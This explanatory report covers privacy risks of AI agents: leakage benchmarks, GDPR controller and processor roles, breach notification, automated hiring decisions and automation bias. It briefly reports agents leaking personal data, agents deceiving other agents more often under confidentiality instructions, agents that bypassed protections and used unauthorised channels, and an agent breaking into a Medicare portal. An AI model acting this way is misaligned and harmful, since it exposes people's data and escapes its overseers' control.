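An employer that only tells its travel agent to "respect privacy" should therefore expect little improvement. It would do better to label the mailbox as highly intrusive and the staff travel form as the preferred source, and tell the agent to follow the labels. However, the experiment assumes that asking the user is always the least intrusive option, and a user who has already connected her travel account might prefer the agent to open it than to ask her another question.

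### Agents that share work or remember

Some systems divide a task among several agents, and each handover can pass on more personal data than the next agent needs. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a healthcare system in which a scheduling agent sent the user an appointment confirmation with no unnecessary personal data, but sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent whose only task was verification.

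A follow-up test used 1,000 scenarios in which agents could see a median of 29 sensitive fields but needed only about three. When several agents worked together, their final answers leaked sensitive data in 27.2% of runs, compared with 43.2% for a single agent. But the messages between agents leaked it in 68.8% of runs, so checking only the final answers would have missed most of the runs with leaks.

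This is weaker evidence about attack-free conditions than it looks, because half the scenarios included a simulated attacker and the headline rates appear to combine both halves. The models were also older, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An unnecessary message between two agents in the same hospital counts as a leak, just as a message to an outsider does. Data minimisation applies inside an organisation too, but the patient would probably care more about a leak to an outsider.

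An agent may also deal with an agent that represents someone else, such as a landlord or a bank. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of invented users, with an average of 147 personal details each, and had pairs of agents talk through tasks such as negotiating with a landlord. Leakage was up to three times as high after six turns of conversation as after one.

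They counted the share of private details leaked, not the share of tasks with a leak, so their lower percentages are not comparable with those of Guo and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B leaked 0.8% of the details that should have stayed private, but it conveyed only 24.5% of the details the task required. Qwen3 4B Thinking leaked 4.0% and conveyed 40.5%. None of the seven models combined high task completion with low leakage. All seven were open-weight models from two older families, and larger current models may do better.

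*Trilemma* (2026) suggests why longer conversations are risky. Its agents had to settle tasks with other agents while knowing of a private wish not to work with someone called Bob. Without any instruction on confidentiality, 71% of them disclosed the wish. A moderate instruction reduced this to 29% and a strong one to 1%. Agents usually reasoned correctly at the start about what to withhold, but some disclosed it later when a deadline approached or another agent asked a direct yes-or-no question. However, agents given confidentiality instructions also deceived others more often.

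Persistent memory needs separate tests because a fact that was harmless in one conversation may surface in another. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) test whether a memory system discloses facts in the wrong setting and whether it deletes them on request. They question the agent before and after the deletion request and count a success only if it knew the fact beforehand, so that a system gets no credit for forgetting something it never learned.

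They also try each of 96 facts under twelve retention policies, one that bars the fact and eleven that allow it. This distinguishes a system that follows the user's policy from one that simply avoids sensitive topics. Systems that remembered useful things well could still do badly on privacy and user control. Restricting what an agent could recall reduced inappropriate disclosures but made the agent less helpful. These tests cover only memory held for one user, so they do not show how an office agent would treat its note about the colleague when someone else uses the agent.

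### How small risks add up

Even an agent that rarely leaks at any one step may be likely to leak at some point in a long task. Suppose the chance of a leak is 2% at each step and the steps are independent. The chance of getting through one step safely is 0.98, so the chance of getting through ten is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.82. The chance of at least one leak is the remainder:

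1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

That is about 18%, and over 50 steps it rises to about 64%.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. An agent that misidentifies who may see a document is likely to repeat the mistake throughout the task, so leaks may cluster in the same tasks. With a 2% chance of a leak per step, the risk over ten steps could be as low as 2%, if the same tasks leak at every step, or as high as 20%, if no task leaks twice. The chance per step may also change during a task, because information the agent reads at one step remains available at later steps.

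The repeated runs by Guo and colleagues show that the simple formula can be far off. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked in 32.5% of tasks in one run. If the runs had been independent, with the same risk for every task, it would have leaked at least once in about 86% of tasks over five runs. The actual figure was 46.0%, which suggests that it leaked almost every time on some tasks and hardly ever on others. Repeating a task is different from adding steps to it, but the number of steps also had little effect. For most agents, the average share of protected items leaked changed by less than 5% between the shortest fifth of runs and the longest fifth.

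This does not necessarily contradict the sharp rise that Sharma and colleagues found in longer conversations. Each extra turn gives the other side another chance to ask for something, whereas an extra step may just mean that the agent opens another file.

Several disclosures that are harmless individually can also reveal something sensitive together, and no calculation of this kind captures that. Suppose the agent tells the booking service to avoid flights on alternate Thursdays, asks for a step-free room, and adds insurance that covers existing medical conditions. The agent never mentions an illness, but together the requests suggest that the colleague is having regular treatment. A reviewer who looked at each message separately might approve all three.

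Lahjouji and Colaco call this compositional leakage. They consider it and inferences drawn across sessions the two risks that existing safeguards cover least. Zhang and colleagues included cases in which an agent could infer a pregnancy from an unnecessary list of purchases. Of the seven kinds of case they tested, this kind produced the most disclosure when they questioned the agents afterwards, 53% on average.

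### Predicting what a particular person would allow

General norms describe what most people accept, but individuals differ. One person might give a restaurant her phone number, while another always refuses. Wu and colleagues' model predicts such differences statistically, and ARIEL, a system by Flemings and colleagues, uses logic.

Suppose a user once let her agent give a bank her full social security number to open an account. The same bank now asks for part of the number, for the same purpose. Since she approved the more revealing disclosure, ARIEL infers that she would approve the less revealing one. A language model uses her earlier decisions to rank types of data, recipients and so on, then places the earlier and new requests in those rankings. A fixed rule then checks whether an earlier decision settles the new request. If none does, the agent asks the user. She can see which earlier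 decision the agent relied on, which is hard to establish when a language model judges the request directly.

Flemings and colleagues compared ARIEL with models that assessed requests directly from the same past decisions. They scored each method on how well it identified requests the user would approve, penalising both wrong approvals and missed ones. ARIEL cut the shortfall from a perfect score by up to 40.6%, and it remained effective with as few as 20 past decisions. The data concerned smart homes and education, so the result may not carry over to office email.

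A system like this can't be better than the decisions it learns from. If a user overshares by mistake, as many people did in Wu et al.'s study, a system that accurately predicts the user's choices will repeat the mistake. It also can't help the colleague, who may never have made any choices the agent could use.

### Disputed norms and the law

Every leak rate depends on which information is counted as private. Guo and colleagues had a language model play three characters, one very protective of privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned, and counted an item as private only if all three objected to its disclosure. A human reviewer agreed with 94.3% of the 157 protected items they checked, which came from 50 tasks. The reviewer also agreed with the judging model about whether a leak had occurred in 46 of those tasks, though all 50 came from a single agent.

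In one disagreement, the reviewer thought hotel staff could reasonably learn some of a guest's personal preferences because this would help them give better service. Personal preferences were among the items agents leaked most, so part of that high leak rate may reflect a debatable norm. People from different countries or workplaces would probably disagree with each other more than this one reviewer disagreed with the list.

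The test data is also synthetic. This protects real people, but in these tests a sensitive fact is often right beside the information the task requires. A real mailbox has thousands of irrelevant messages and many people whose roles are unclear. Leaks could be less likely there, because the agent never comes across the sensitive message, or more likely, because it cannot tell who should see what. In the study by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.4 both wrote the tasks and judged the results, so any blind spots it has could affect both.

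Breaking a privacy norm is different from breaking the law. Guo and colleagues link each protected item to legal provisions and report more violations of the GDPR's general rules, such as Article 6 on lawful bases, than of Article 9 on special category data. But a model was used to classify which disclosures the law prohibited, based on a short description of an invented case. A regulator would also want to know who the controller was, what it had told people and which lawful basis it relied on.

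Some improper flows may not break any privacy law. In Texas, for instance, perhaps only employment law would forbid the agent from telling the manager about the colleague's access needs. In the EU, purpose limitation is close to contextual integrity, but the newer AI Act adds little to that protection. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act does not adequately address what happens when an agent works across someone's personal and professional life.

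Conversely, the employer could be in breach of data minimisation even if the agent has a leak rate of zero. The agent might read all of the colleague's correspondence, book the right room and never mention the rest to anyone.

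## Which organisation answers to data protection regulators?

When the office agent books the Lisbon trip, the employer answers to the regulator for most of what happens to the travellers' data, because it decided that the agent should arrange staff travel and connected it to the mailbox. The agent provider and the model company have fewer duties as long as they use the data only to supply their service. The booking site, the hotel and the airline answer for their own records. Responsibility under the GDPR depends on what each organisation actually does, so a small change in the facts can shift it from one company to another.

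### Deciding purposes and means

The GDPR defines a controller as whoever, "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means" of processing (Article 4(7)). Regulators look at who made those decisions in practice and treat a contract only as evidence. In 2006, under an earlier EU law with essentially the same definition, they concluded that SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, was a controller. SWIFT had presented itself as the banks' processor, but it had decided on its own to give data to the US Treasury.

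Few employers design the software they use, but under the EDPB's 2021 guidelines on controllers and processors, an employer that buys a finished product is still the controller if it knows and approves how the product handles data. The controller must decide the *essential means*: which kinds of data to use, about whom, for how long, and who may have access. It can leave non-essential means, such as the choice of software and the details of security, to a processor.

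This division is hard to apply to agents, because choosing which messages to open is an essential decision and the model makes it during a task. The model cannot be a controller, so the practical question is who set the limits on its choices. An employer that connects a whole mailbox has set those limits by making every message available to the agent. If the agent provider keeps every memory for five years and customers cannot shorten that period, a regulator might well ask whether the provider has begun to decide essential means itself.

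A processor must be a separate organisation from the controller, and the two need a contract that meets Article 28. Under that contract, the processor acts only on documented instructions, keeps the data secure, helps the controller respond to people's requests, deletes or returns the data at the end, and allows audits. Regulators can fine a processor directly for breaching its own duties.

Two organisations are *joint controllers* when they decide purposes and means together, or when their separate decisions fit together so closely that the processing could not happen without both. The Court of Justice interprets this broadly. In 2018, it held that the administrator of a Facebook fan page was jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting data about visitors, although the administrator received only anonymous statistics. A year later, it held that Fashion ID, an online clothes shop whose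 site had a Facebook "Like" button, was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

Joint controllers must agree which of them will perform which duties and make the main points of that agreement available to data subjects. Data subjects may still exercise their rights against any of the controllers (Article 26).

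The EDPB's guidelines contain an example close to the Lisbon trip. A travel agency sends customers' details to an airline and a hotel chain, and all three are separate controllers because each uses the data for its own business. If they build a shared platform for package deals and decide together what it stores and who can see it, they are joint controllers for the platform. An agent provider and a booking site that pooled traveller profiles to rank hotels would probably be joint controllers too.

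### The Lisbon trip, flow by flow

The table assigns roles for the common configuration described at the start, and its numbers refer to the fourteen flows listed there.

| Data | Organisation handling it | Role | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request, stored note and itinerary (1, 13, 14) | Agent provider | Processor | It hosts the agent and its memory for the employer |
| Prompts, messages and search results (2, 5, parts of 7, 9 and 12) | Model company | Sub-processor | The agent provider engages it to run the model |
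| Mailbox and calendar searches (3, 4, 6, 7) | Employer, or the company that hosts its email | Employer as controller, any host as processor | The employer decided to open these records to the agent |
| Travellers' details, offers and confirmation (8, 9, 12) | Booking service | Separate controller | It sells bookings under its own terms and keeps its own records |
| Payment (10) | Payment firm and bank | Separate controllers, as a rule | They have their own legal duties, for example on fraud |
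| Guest and passenger records (11) | Hotel and airline | Separate controllers | They use the data to serve the travellers and meet their own legal duties |

The employer is the controller for its own part in every data flow, including the decision to send data to the hotel. The agent provider may be both a processor for the contents of the mailbox and a controller for the records it keeps to bill its customers.

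The AEPD reaches similar results in its February 2026 guidelines, where it also uses its comparison between an agent and a human assistant to decide who is a controller or processor. In its example, a health facility's agent automatically contacts an insurer's system to report the cost of treating insured patients. Both organisations are controllers, just as they would be if a clerk had sent the figures. The facility therefore does not need a processor contract with the insurer, but each needs its own lawful basis and, for health data, its own exception under Article 9.

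An outside service has no role under data protection law if the agent only asks it for opening hours and sends nothing that identifies a user. The AEPD regards a service as a processor if the agent sends it personal data to store or translate for the employer. A car rental agency that gives the agent an employee's billing details is a controller disclosing data to another controller. An organisation that runs the whole agent on its own machines has no outside suppliers to classify, though few agents work without contacting outside services.

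The AEPD expects the controller to design and document these flows, listing each system, the third party behind it and that party's role. The employer should also update its record of processing activities, the internal register that Article 30 requires, when an agent adds recipients, sends data to new countries or changes how long the employer keeps it.

### The agent picks an unlisted service

If the approved booking service has no step-free rooms, the agent might search the web and try a site that nobody at the employer has heard of. That site becomes a separate controller once it receives the travellers' names. The employer has still disclosed the data, because it allowed the agent to choose the recipient. It needs a lawful basis for the disclosure and must be able to tell both travellers who received their details. If the site is outside Europe, the employer must also follow the GDPR's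 transfer rules.

A tool the agent uses can cause more trouble than a booking site. If the hotel replies in Portuguese, the agent might paste the message, including the colleague's access needs, into a free online translator. Under the AEPD's analysis, the translation service is a processor, but it has no contract with the employer. Its terms may also let it keep the text for its own use, which would make it a controller holding health data.

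The agent provider may be at fault too. Article 28 bars a processor from engaging another processor without the controller's written authorisation. Many business contracts give that authorisation in general terms, on condition that the provider announces each new sub-processor in advance so that the customer can object. An agent that selects a tool halfway through a task leaves the customer no time to object. The EDPB also concluded in a 2024 opinion that controllers should have the identity of every processor and sub-processor readily available. An employer cannot do this if the sub-processors change with each booking. An approved list of services, one of the measures that the AEPD suggests, solves this but gives the agent fewer options, so it might have to report that it found no suitable room.

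### The provider trains on the data

An agent provider that uses the employer's mailbox to improve a model for all its customers is pursuing its own purpose, so it is a controller for that use. Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that oversteps its instructions in this way is treated as a controller. The provider then needs its own lawful basis and must tell people what it is doing. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has told several companies that training on private messages does not comply with the GDPR.

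A provider can improve the service without changing its role. If the employer asks the provider to adjust a model on the employer's travel records, and only the employer uses the result, the provider is still following instructions. The AEPD gives retraining and security as examples of purposes that suppliers may pursue for themselves, and accepts that some of this extra processing could be lawful.

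The employer's own position depends on what it agreed to. If it accepted terms that allow training, it chose to give its staff's messages to another controller, and it would struggle to justify sharing the colleague's remark about his impairment. If the contract prohibited training and the provider did it anyway, the employer has a good defence. In a 2023 case about a Covid-19 app that a private company built for Lithuania's public health centre, the Court of Justice held that regulators can fine a controller for what a processor does on its behalf, but not where the processor acted for its own purposes or in a way the controller could not reasonably have agreed to.

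That defence is more convincing if the employer checked its supplier. The AEPD expects a controller to examine contracts and terms of service, retention periods and international transfers, and to consider alternatives that comply better. Where the processing could seriously affect people, it also wants evidence beyond the paperwork, such as tests and reports of incidents at other organisations. In November, the ICO took the same view of advertising, concluding that organisations need evidence about data sources, purposes and controls and should not rely on contractual assurances alone.

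The EDPB does not accept unequal bargaining power as a reason to sign terms that break the GDPR. A small firm that cannot negotiate compliant terms with a large AI company has to find another provider or do without one.

### A private person runs the agent at home

The GDPR does not apply to a person acting "in the course of a purely personal or household activity" (Article 2(2)(c)). Recital 18 gives private correspondence and keeping addresses as examples. If the employee uses an agent at home to plan a weekend away with a friend, she needs no lawful basis for searching her own email for the dates he is available, and she doesn't have to send him a privacy notice.

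The Court of Justice reads the household exemption narrowly. In 2003, it held that the exemption did not cover Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had published details about fellow parishioners on a public website. In 2014, it reached the same conclusion about a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the street. The exemption would normally cover an agent that organised a private dinner, but not one that posted the guests' names and dietary needs on a public page or used the same contacts to find customers for its user's business.

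The household exemption covers only the private individual. Under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing. A company that hosts a consumer agent must therefore secure data about a user's friends, limit what it keeps and respond if one of them asks for a copy. The company will often be a controller, because it decides how its standard service stores and uses data, with few instructions from the user. The AEPD excluded domestic use from its guidelines but noted that it may also raise compliance questions.

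When someone runs an open-source agent and its model on their own laptop, there may be no company processing the data. A friend whose details the agent handles would then have no organisation to complain to, unless the agent passes those details to an outside service. OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers and connect to their email, files and accounts, comes close to this arrangement, though many users connect it to a commercial model. In February 2026, the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned of serious security risks in OpenClaw and similar experimental agents. It advised people and organisations not to use them on systems that hold sensitive or confidential data.

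The Dutch warning also matters for employers, because an employee may connect her private agent to her work account. Handling office email is not a household activity. The employer is still the controller for that email and may have to treat the connection as a breach, because the messages have gone to software and companies it never approved. If the employee did this for her own ends and against company rules, she could become a controller for that use.

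### Can a deployer answer for what it could not foresee?

A deployer might object that these rules assume more control than it has. It has to answer to a regulator when an agent it bought does something nobody asked for, though even the developer of the underlying model cannot fully predict what the model will do.

In its January 2026 report, the ICO acknowledges that greater agency leaves developers and deployers without full control over how their systems behave, but says they still control whether to deploy those systems and how much risk to tolerate. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said more bluntly in October that autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance", as Stan reported.

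The ICO's reply is convincing for the most common failures. An employer can predict that an agent with access to the whole mailbox will sometimes disclose too much, as even the best-performing agents did in tests. It may be unable to predict that the agent will mention the colleague's impairment to a particular client, but it can still narrow the agent's access, just as it decides which files a new clerk may open without foreseeing every mistake.

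European case law does not treat every data protection failure as the organisation's fault. The GDPR requires security measures that are appropriate to the risk, not perfect ones. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that the theft of millions of people's records by hackers from Bulgaria's tax agency did not by itself prove that the agency's measures were inadequate, though the agency had to show that they were appropriate. The same month, in a case about the German property company Deutsche Wohnen, the court ruled that regulators can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement. A deployer that had tested its agent, restricted the agent's tools and watched for errors could therefore break the GDPR through an extremely unusual failure and still avoid a fine. The regulator could still order it to stop using the agent, because such an order does not depend on fault.

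The objection is stronger when a deployer lacks the information to judge the risk. A travel manager at a company of 40 people cannot test a model for leaks or find out what its developer changed last week. The ICO recognises part of this problem. It thinks members of the public are unlikely to have the skills to govern an agent themselves, and expects suppliers to apply good governance before the sale and make sure their systems suit their customers. But a supplier that acts only as a processor has fewer duties under the GDPR than its customer, although it may know far more about the product. The ICO's earlier consultation on generative AI supply chains, *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, found that organisations' differing levels of control made it complicated to allocate accountability.

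### Guidance, enquiries, commitments and fines

In 2026 the ICO has produced several kinds of document on agents, and news reports can make them sound more forceful than they are. Its January report listed uncertainty about controller and processor roles first among the new risks. However, on the report's *Next steps* page, the ICO asks people not to read it as guidance or as a statement of what the regulator expects.

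The call for evidence, which opened on 8 October, goes further. For each of six themes, including accountability, the ICO explains the problem, sets out its expectations and asks for evidence. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests for evidence across the themes. Five concern accountability, and in the most specific of these the ICO asks what developers should tell deployers so that the parties can settle who is controller and who is processor. If the answer became a duty, it would directly address the small company's problem. The ICO also asked whether uncertainty about data protection had delayed or stopped deployments, and it accepted that policy alone cannot solve many of the challenges. The call is not binding, but it will inform a statutory code, which, as Rijo noted in his earlier article, the ICO takes into account when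 it enforces the law.

On the day it opened the call, the ICO announced that it had made enquiries of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The enquiries are about recent tests and deployments in which agents reportedly bypassed protections, used unauthorised channels and in some cases reached outside systems such as Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

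The ICO also named ten developers that had changed how they handle personal data or had committed to do so: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. These commitments came from a separate programme on *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The companies promised clearer information, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher checks on safeguards. Stan reports that the ICO is monitoring whether they keep these promises. The ICO stopped dealing with an eleventh company, Elon Musk's xAI, through the programme's ordinary process when it opened a formal investigation into xAI's Grok chatbot.

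In the post *AI agents*, the Australian governance consultant Neely (2026) stresses that these steps are not penalties and that the ICO has found nobody in breach. He also points out that the ICO told the government that current methods of training foundation models make compliance technically difficult, so it does not present existing law as complete.

| Step | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early analysis | ICO report on agents, January 2026 | None |
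| Guidance | AEPD guidelines, February 2026 | Shows how the regulator interprets the law; courts may disagree |
| Public warning | Dutch warning about OpenClaw, February 2026 | Advice, with no finding against a particular user |
| Call for evidence | ICO, October 2026 | Not binding; informs a later statutory code |
| Enquiries | ICO questions to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | No finding; a formal investigation may follow |
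| Commitments | Ten developers' promises to the ICO | The regulator monitors them and can still investigate |
| Formal investigation | ICO investigation of xAI over Grok | May end in an order, a fine or no action |
| Fine | Italian regulator's €5 million fine against Luka, maker of the Replika chatbot, 2025 | Binding unless a court overturns it |

The Italian fine concerned a companion chatbot, not an agent that acts in other systems. None of the British, Irish, Spanish or Dutch steps described here was a fine. It is hard to establish whether any regulator has fined an organisation specifically for what an agent did, because Europe alone has dozens of national and regional data protection authorities, and not all of them publish decisions promptly.

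The GDPR's existing penalties apply to the use of agents. A controller that let an agent use health data without a valid exception could face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €10 million or 2% for failing to sign a proper processor contract or to report a breach. Regulators can fine both controllers and processors, and any compensation for the people affected is separate.

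### Business associates in US health care

Many US state privacy laws have borrowed the terms controller and processor. The closest federal equivalent to a processor is the *business associate* under HIPAA, the health privacy law. A business associate is a company that creates, receives, stores or transmits patients' information on behalf of a covered entity, such as a hospital, doctor or insurer. If a hospital's agent reads patient records to arrange appointments, the agent provider is a business associate, and so is a model company that receives the records from that provider.

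As in Europe, a vendor's role depends on the work it does, so it cannot avoid that role by declining to sign the required contract. The US Department of Health and Human Services applies this strictly, and its cloud computing guidance treats a company that stores encrypted patient data as a business associate even if it has no key and cannot read the data. The department can penalise business associates directly. They may use patient information only as their contract or the law allows, so an agent provider could not train a general model on it without that permission.

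If a patient downloads her own medical records and gives them to a consumer agent, HIPAA does not cover the agent's provider, because the provider is not working for a hospital. The provider would still be responsible for those records under the GDPR.

### Reporting a breach

A *personal data breach* is a security failure that leads to personal data being lost, destroyed or altered, or being disclosed or accessed without authorisation. Suppose the office agent emails the Lisbon itinerary, including the colleague's access needs, to a client with a similar name, and the agent provider is the first to notice the error.

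1. As a processor, the provider must tell the employer "without undue delay" (Article 33(2)). It does not assess how serious the breach is before reporting it.
2. The employer, as controller, assesses the risk to the colleague. Unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk, it must notify its data protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, and explain any later notification.
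3. If the risk is high, the employer must also tell the colleague without undue delay, in plain language (Article 34).
4. Whatever the level of risk, the employer records what happened, what the effects were and what it did about them.

In this case, the employer might reasonably decide that a trusted client who deletes the email at once poses little risk. That conclusion would be harder to reach if the agent had sent the details to a public mailing list.

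The 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach, which the EDPB takes to mean being reasonably certain that one has occurred. A controller usually becomes aware when its processor tells it. Agents complicate this because they may log an error hours or weeks before a person looks at it. An unread log entry probably does not start the 72 hours, but an employer that never checked its logs would have trouble showing that it had appropriate measures to detect breaches.

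An agent's mistake may be unlawful without being a breach of this kind. If the agent gives an approved hotel a colleague's full medical history when the hotel needed only his room preference, the employer has probably broken the rule on data minimisation. It is less clear whether there was also a security failure, since the agent contacted the approved hotel through a permitted channel. A cautious employer would treat the disclosure as a breach anyway, because nobody had authorised the hotel to see that history.

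The UK has the same 72-hour rule. In the EU, the Commission's digital omnibus would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notification to the regulator only when the risk is high. Regulators would then rarely hear about the small leaks that agents most often cause. HIPAA sets longer deadlines. A business associate has up to 60 days after discovering a breach to tell the covered entity, which generally has up to 60 days to tell patients, though neither may delay unreasonably.

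### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, a website with data about Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Australian government revealed this in September and confirmed that the agent had accessed public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

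Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed the company had disclosed it so late. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) also reports that three other government systems may have been compromised. The government did not learn of the June breach until September, but OpenAI may not be responsible for all of the delay in telling the public. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) cites emails and text messages that show delays and worries within the government too.

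Australia's Privacy Act 1988 places its duties on any organisation it covers that "holds" personal information, meaning that the organisation possesses or controls a record of it. Unlike the GDPR, the Act does not distinguish between controllers and processors. Under its notifiable data breaches scheme, an organisation that holds the information must notify the Australian privacy regulator and the people affected if unauthorised access is likely to cause someone serious harm. It has up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach, and must notify as soon as practicable once it has reasonable grounds to believe that one occurred.

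That duty probably did not arise on the facts announced in September, because no personal information appears to have been involved. If the files had contained patients' details, the duty would have fallen first on the government agency that held them. The scheme does not generally require an outsider whose software gets into a system to warn the system's owner. OpenAI might have had its own duties if its agent had copied personal information, because it would then have held that information too.

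The GDPR would leave a similar gap. If an AI company's agent broke into a European health portal during the company's own testing, the company would be the controller for any personal data it collected and would almost certainly lack the lawful basis it needed. But Article 33 would require the portal's operator to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about the breach, and the AI company might be the only one that knew about it. The article wouldn't expressly require the company to tell the operator.

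## When may an agent make a decision about a person without a human?

In the EU, an agent may make an important decision about someone on its own only if the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The UK dropped most of this restriction in February 2026, and California relies mainly on notices and limited rights to opt out. Organisations often avoid the restriction by having an employee approve what the software proposes. Whether that works depends on what the employee actually does, and in experiments people often approve wrong recommendations.

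### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The right covers decisions based on *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, such as predicting their performance at work. The Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition, so an organisation must comply even if nobody objects.

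A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights, for example by cancelling a contract or refusing a benefit. The AEPD tests for similarly significant effects using the European regulators' 2017 guidelines. A decision meets the test if it could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or, in the most extreme cases, exclude people or discriminate against them. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives online credit refusals and recruitment without human intervention as examples. Choosing the colleague's hotel in Lisbon would not meet the test. Leaving him off a project abroad because of the stored note might, if the posting mattered to his pay or career.

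The three exceptions are narrow for an employer that wants an agent to choose between job applicants. Regulators accept in their guidelines that automation may be necessary for a contract when a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications, but it would be harder to justify for a few hundred. Consent is doubtful because applicants may fear that they won't get the job if they refuse. A law can authorise automated decisions only if it includes suitable safeguards.

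An employer that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. It may not base the decision on special category data unless she has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. CVs often contain such data, for example a trade union post or an illness that explains a gap in employment.

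### Screening 400 applicants

Suppose a company advertises for a transport planner and 400 people apply. Its agent handles the applications in five steps, and a manager sees the result only between the fourth and fifth steps.

| Step | What the agent does | Applicants still in | Is this the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies each application into a standard form | 400 | Normally no, but misreading a qualification could decide the outcome |
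| 2 | Removes people without a required certificate | 310 | Yes, for the 90 people removed |
| 3 | Scores the rest from 0 to 100 against the job description | 310 | Probably, for the 290 people whose scores are too low |
| 4 | Shortlists the top 20 and drafts emails to everyone | 20 | No, it applies the scores |
| 5 | Sends 20 invitations and 380 rejections once the manager clicks "approve all" | 20 | No, it carries out the earlier decisions |

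The company might say that the agent only does preparatory work and the manager decides. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-reporting company, argued much the same after a bank refused a woman a loan because of her SCHUFA score. It said it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision.

The Court of Justice rejected this in December 2023, holding that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans. The Court of Justice was also concerned that treating only the bank as making a decision would leave a gap in protection, because Article 22 would not cover SCHUFA and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

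In the hiring example, the score at step 3 is therefore probably the decision for the 290 people below the cut-off, even though a manager clicks a button two steps later. The case is even clearer for the 90 people removed at step 2, because no later step could bring them back. A person wrote the rule about certificates, but that is different from considering an individual application. If an outside vendor calculates the scores as a separate controller, the vendor may be making the automated decision, as SCHUFA was.

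"Draws strongly" is a vague test, and the company could try to show that its manager treats the scores as one factor among several. Records of how often she overrules the agent would help. If she rarely did, that would not prove she draws strongly on the scores, since she might be agreeing with good recommendations. But if she had never reinstated a rejected candidate in a year of recruitment, the company would struggle to show that the scores were only one factor.

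### Does approving the shortlist count?

Under the regulators' guidelines, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

A Dutch court applied similar criteria to Uber, which had deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports that Uber failed to show meaningful human intervention for three of the drivers. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the automated outcome.

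The hiring manager has the authority but lacks the information. If she spends ten minutes on the shortlist, each of the 20 people on it gets 30 seconds. She spends no time on the 380 people being rejected, who are the ones who need protection, so their rejections are very likely solely automated. Her approval may count as human involvement for the 20 on the shortlist, who will also meet a human at interview.

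Checking a sample would improve the process but would not solve the legal problem. Suppose that 19 of the 380 rejections are wrong and the manager reads 40 of the rejected applications, chosen at random. On average, the sample will contain 19 × 40 ÷ 380 = 2 of the mistakes. Even if she spots both, 17 remain. She can use the sample to judge whether the agent works, and might then correct its instructions and run it again, but she still has not considered the other 340 people.

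For every rejection to be a human decision, someone would have to look at the original applications and have real freedom to disagree with the agent. Approving everything with one click would not be enough, nor would it meet any of the exceptions for automated decisions. At three minutes each, 380 applications would take 19 hours, which is much of the time the agent was meant to save. The company could reduce the work by having the agent only sort applications into a reading order, or it could accept that the decisions are automated and try to meet one of the exceptions.

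### How often reviewers catch mistakes

Even a manager who reads every application may be too ready to agree with the agent, a tendency called *automation bias*. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations, some with recommendations from a simulated AI. Participants chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time.

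Professionals can also fail to catch an AI system's errors. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from a fair one. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), 181 recruiters each assessed 44 CVs, and those with a better AI system put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with a weaker one. As agents improve, their remaining mistakes may therefore become harder for reviewers to notice.

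Researchers can measure automation bias more clearly in medicine because they know the right answer. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
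| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

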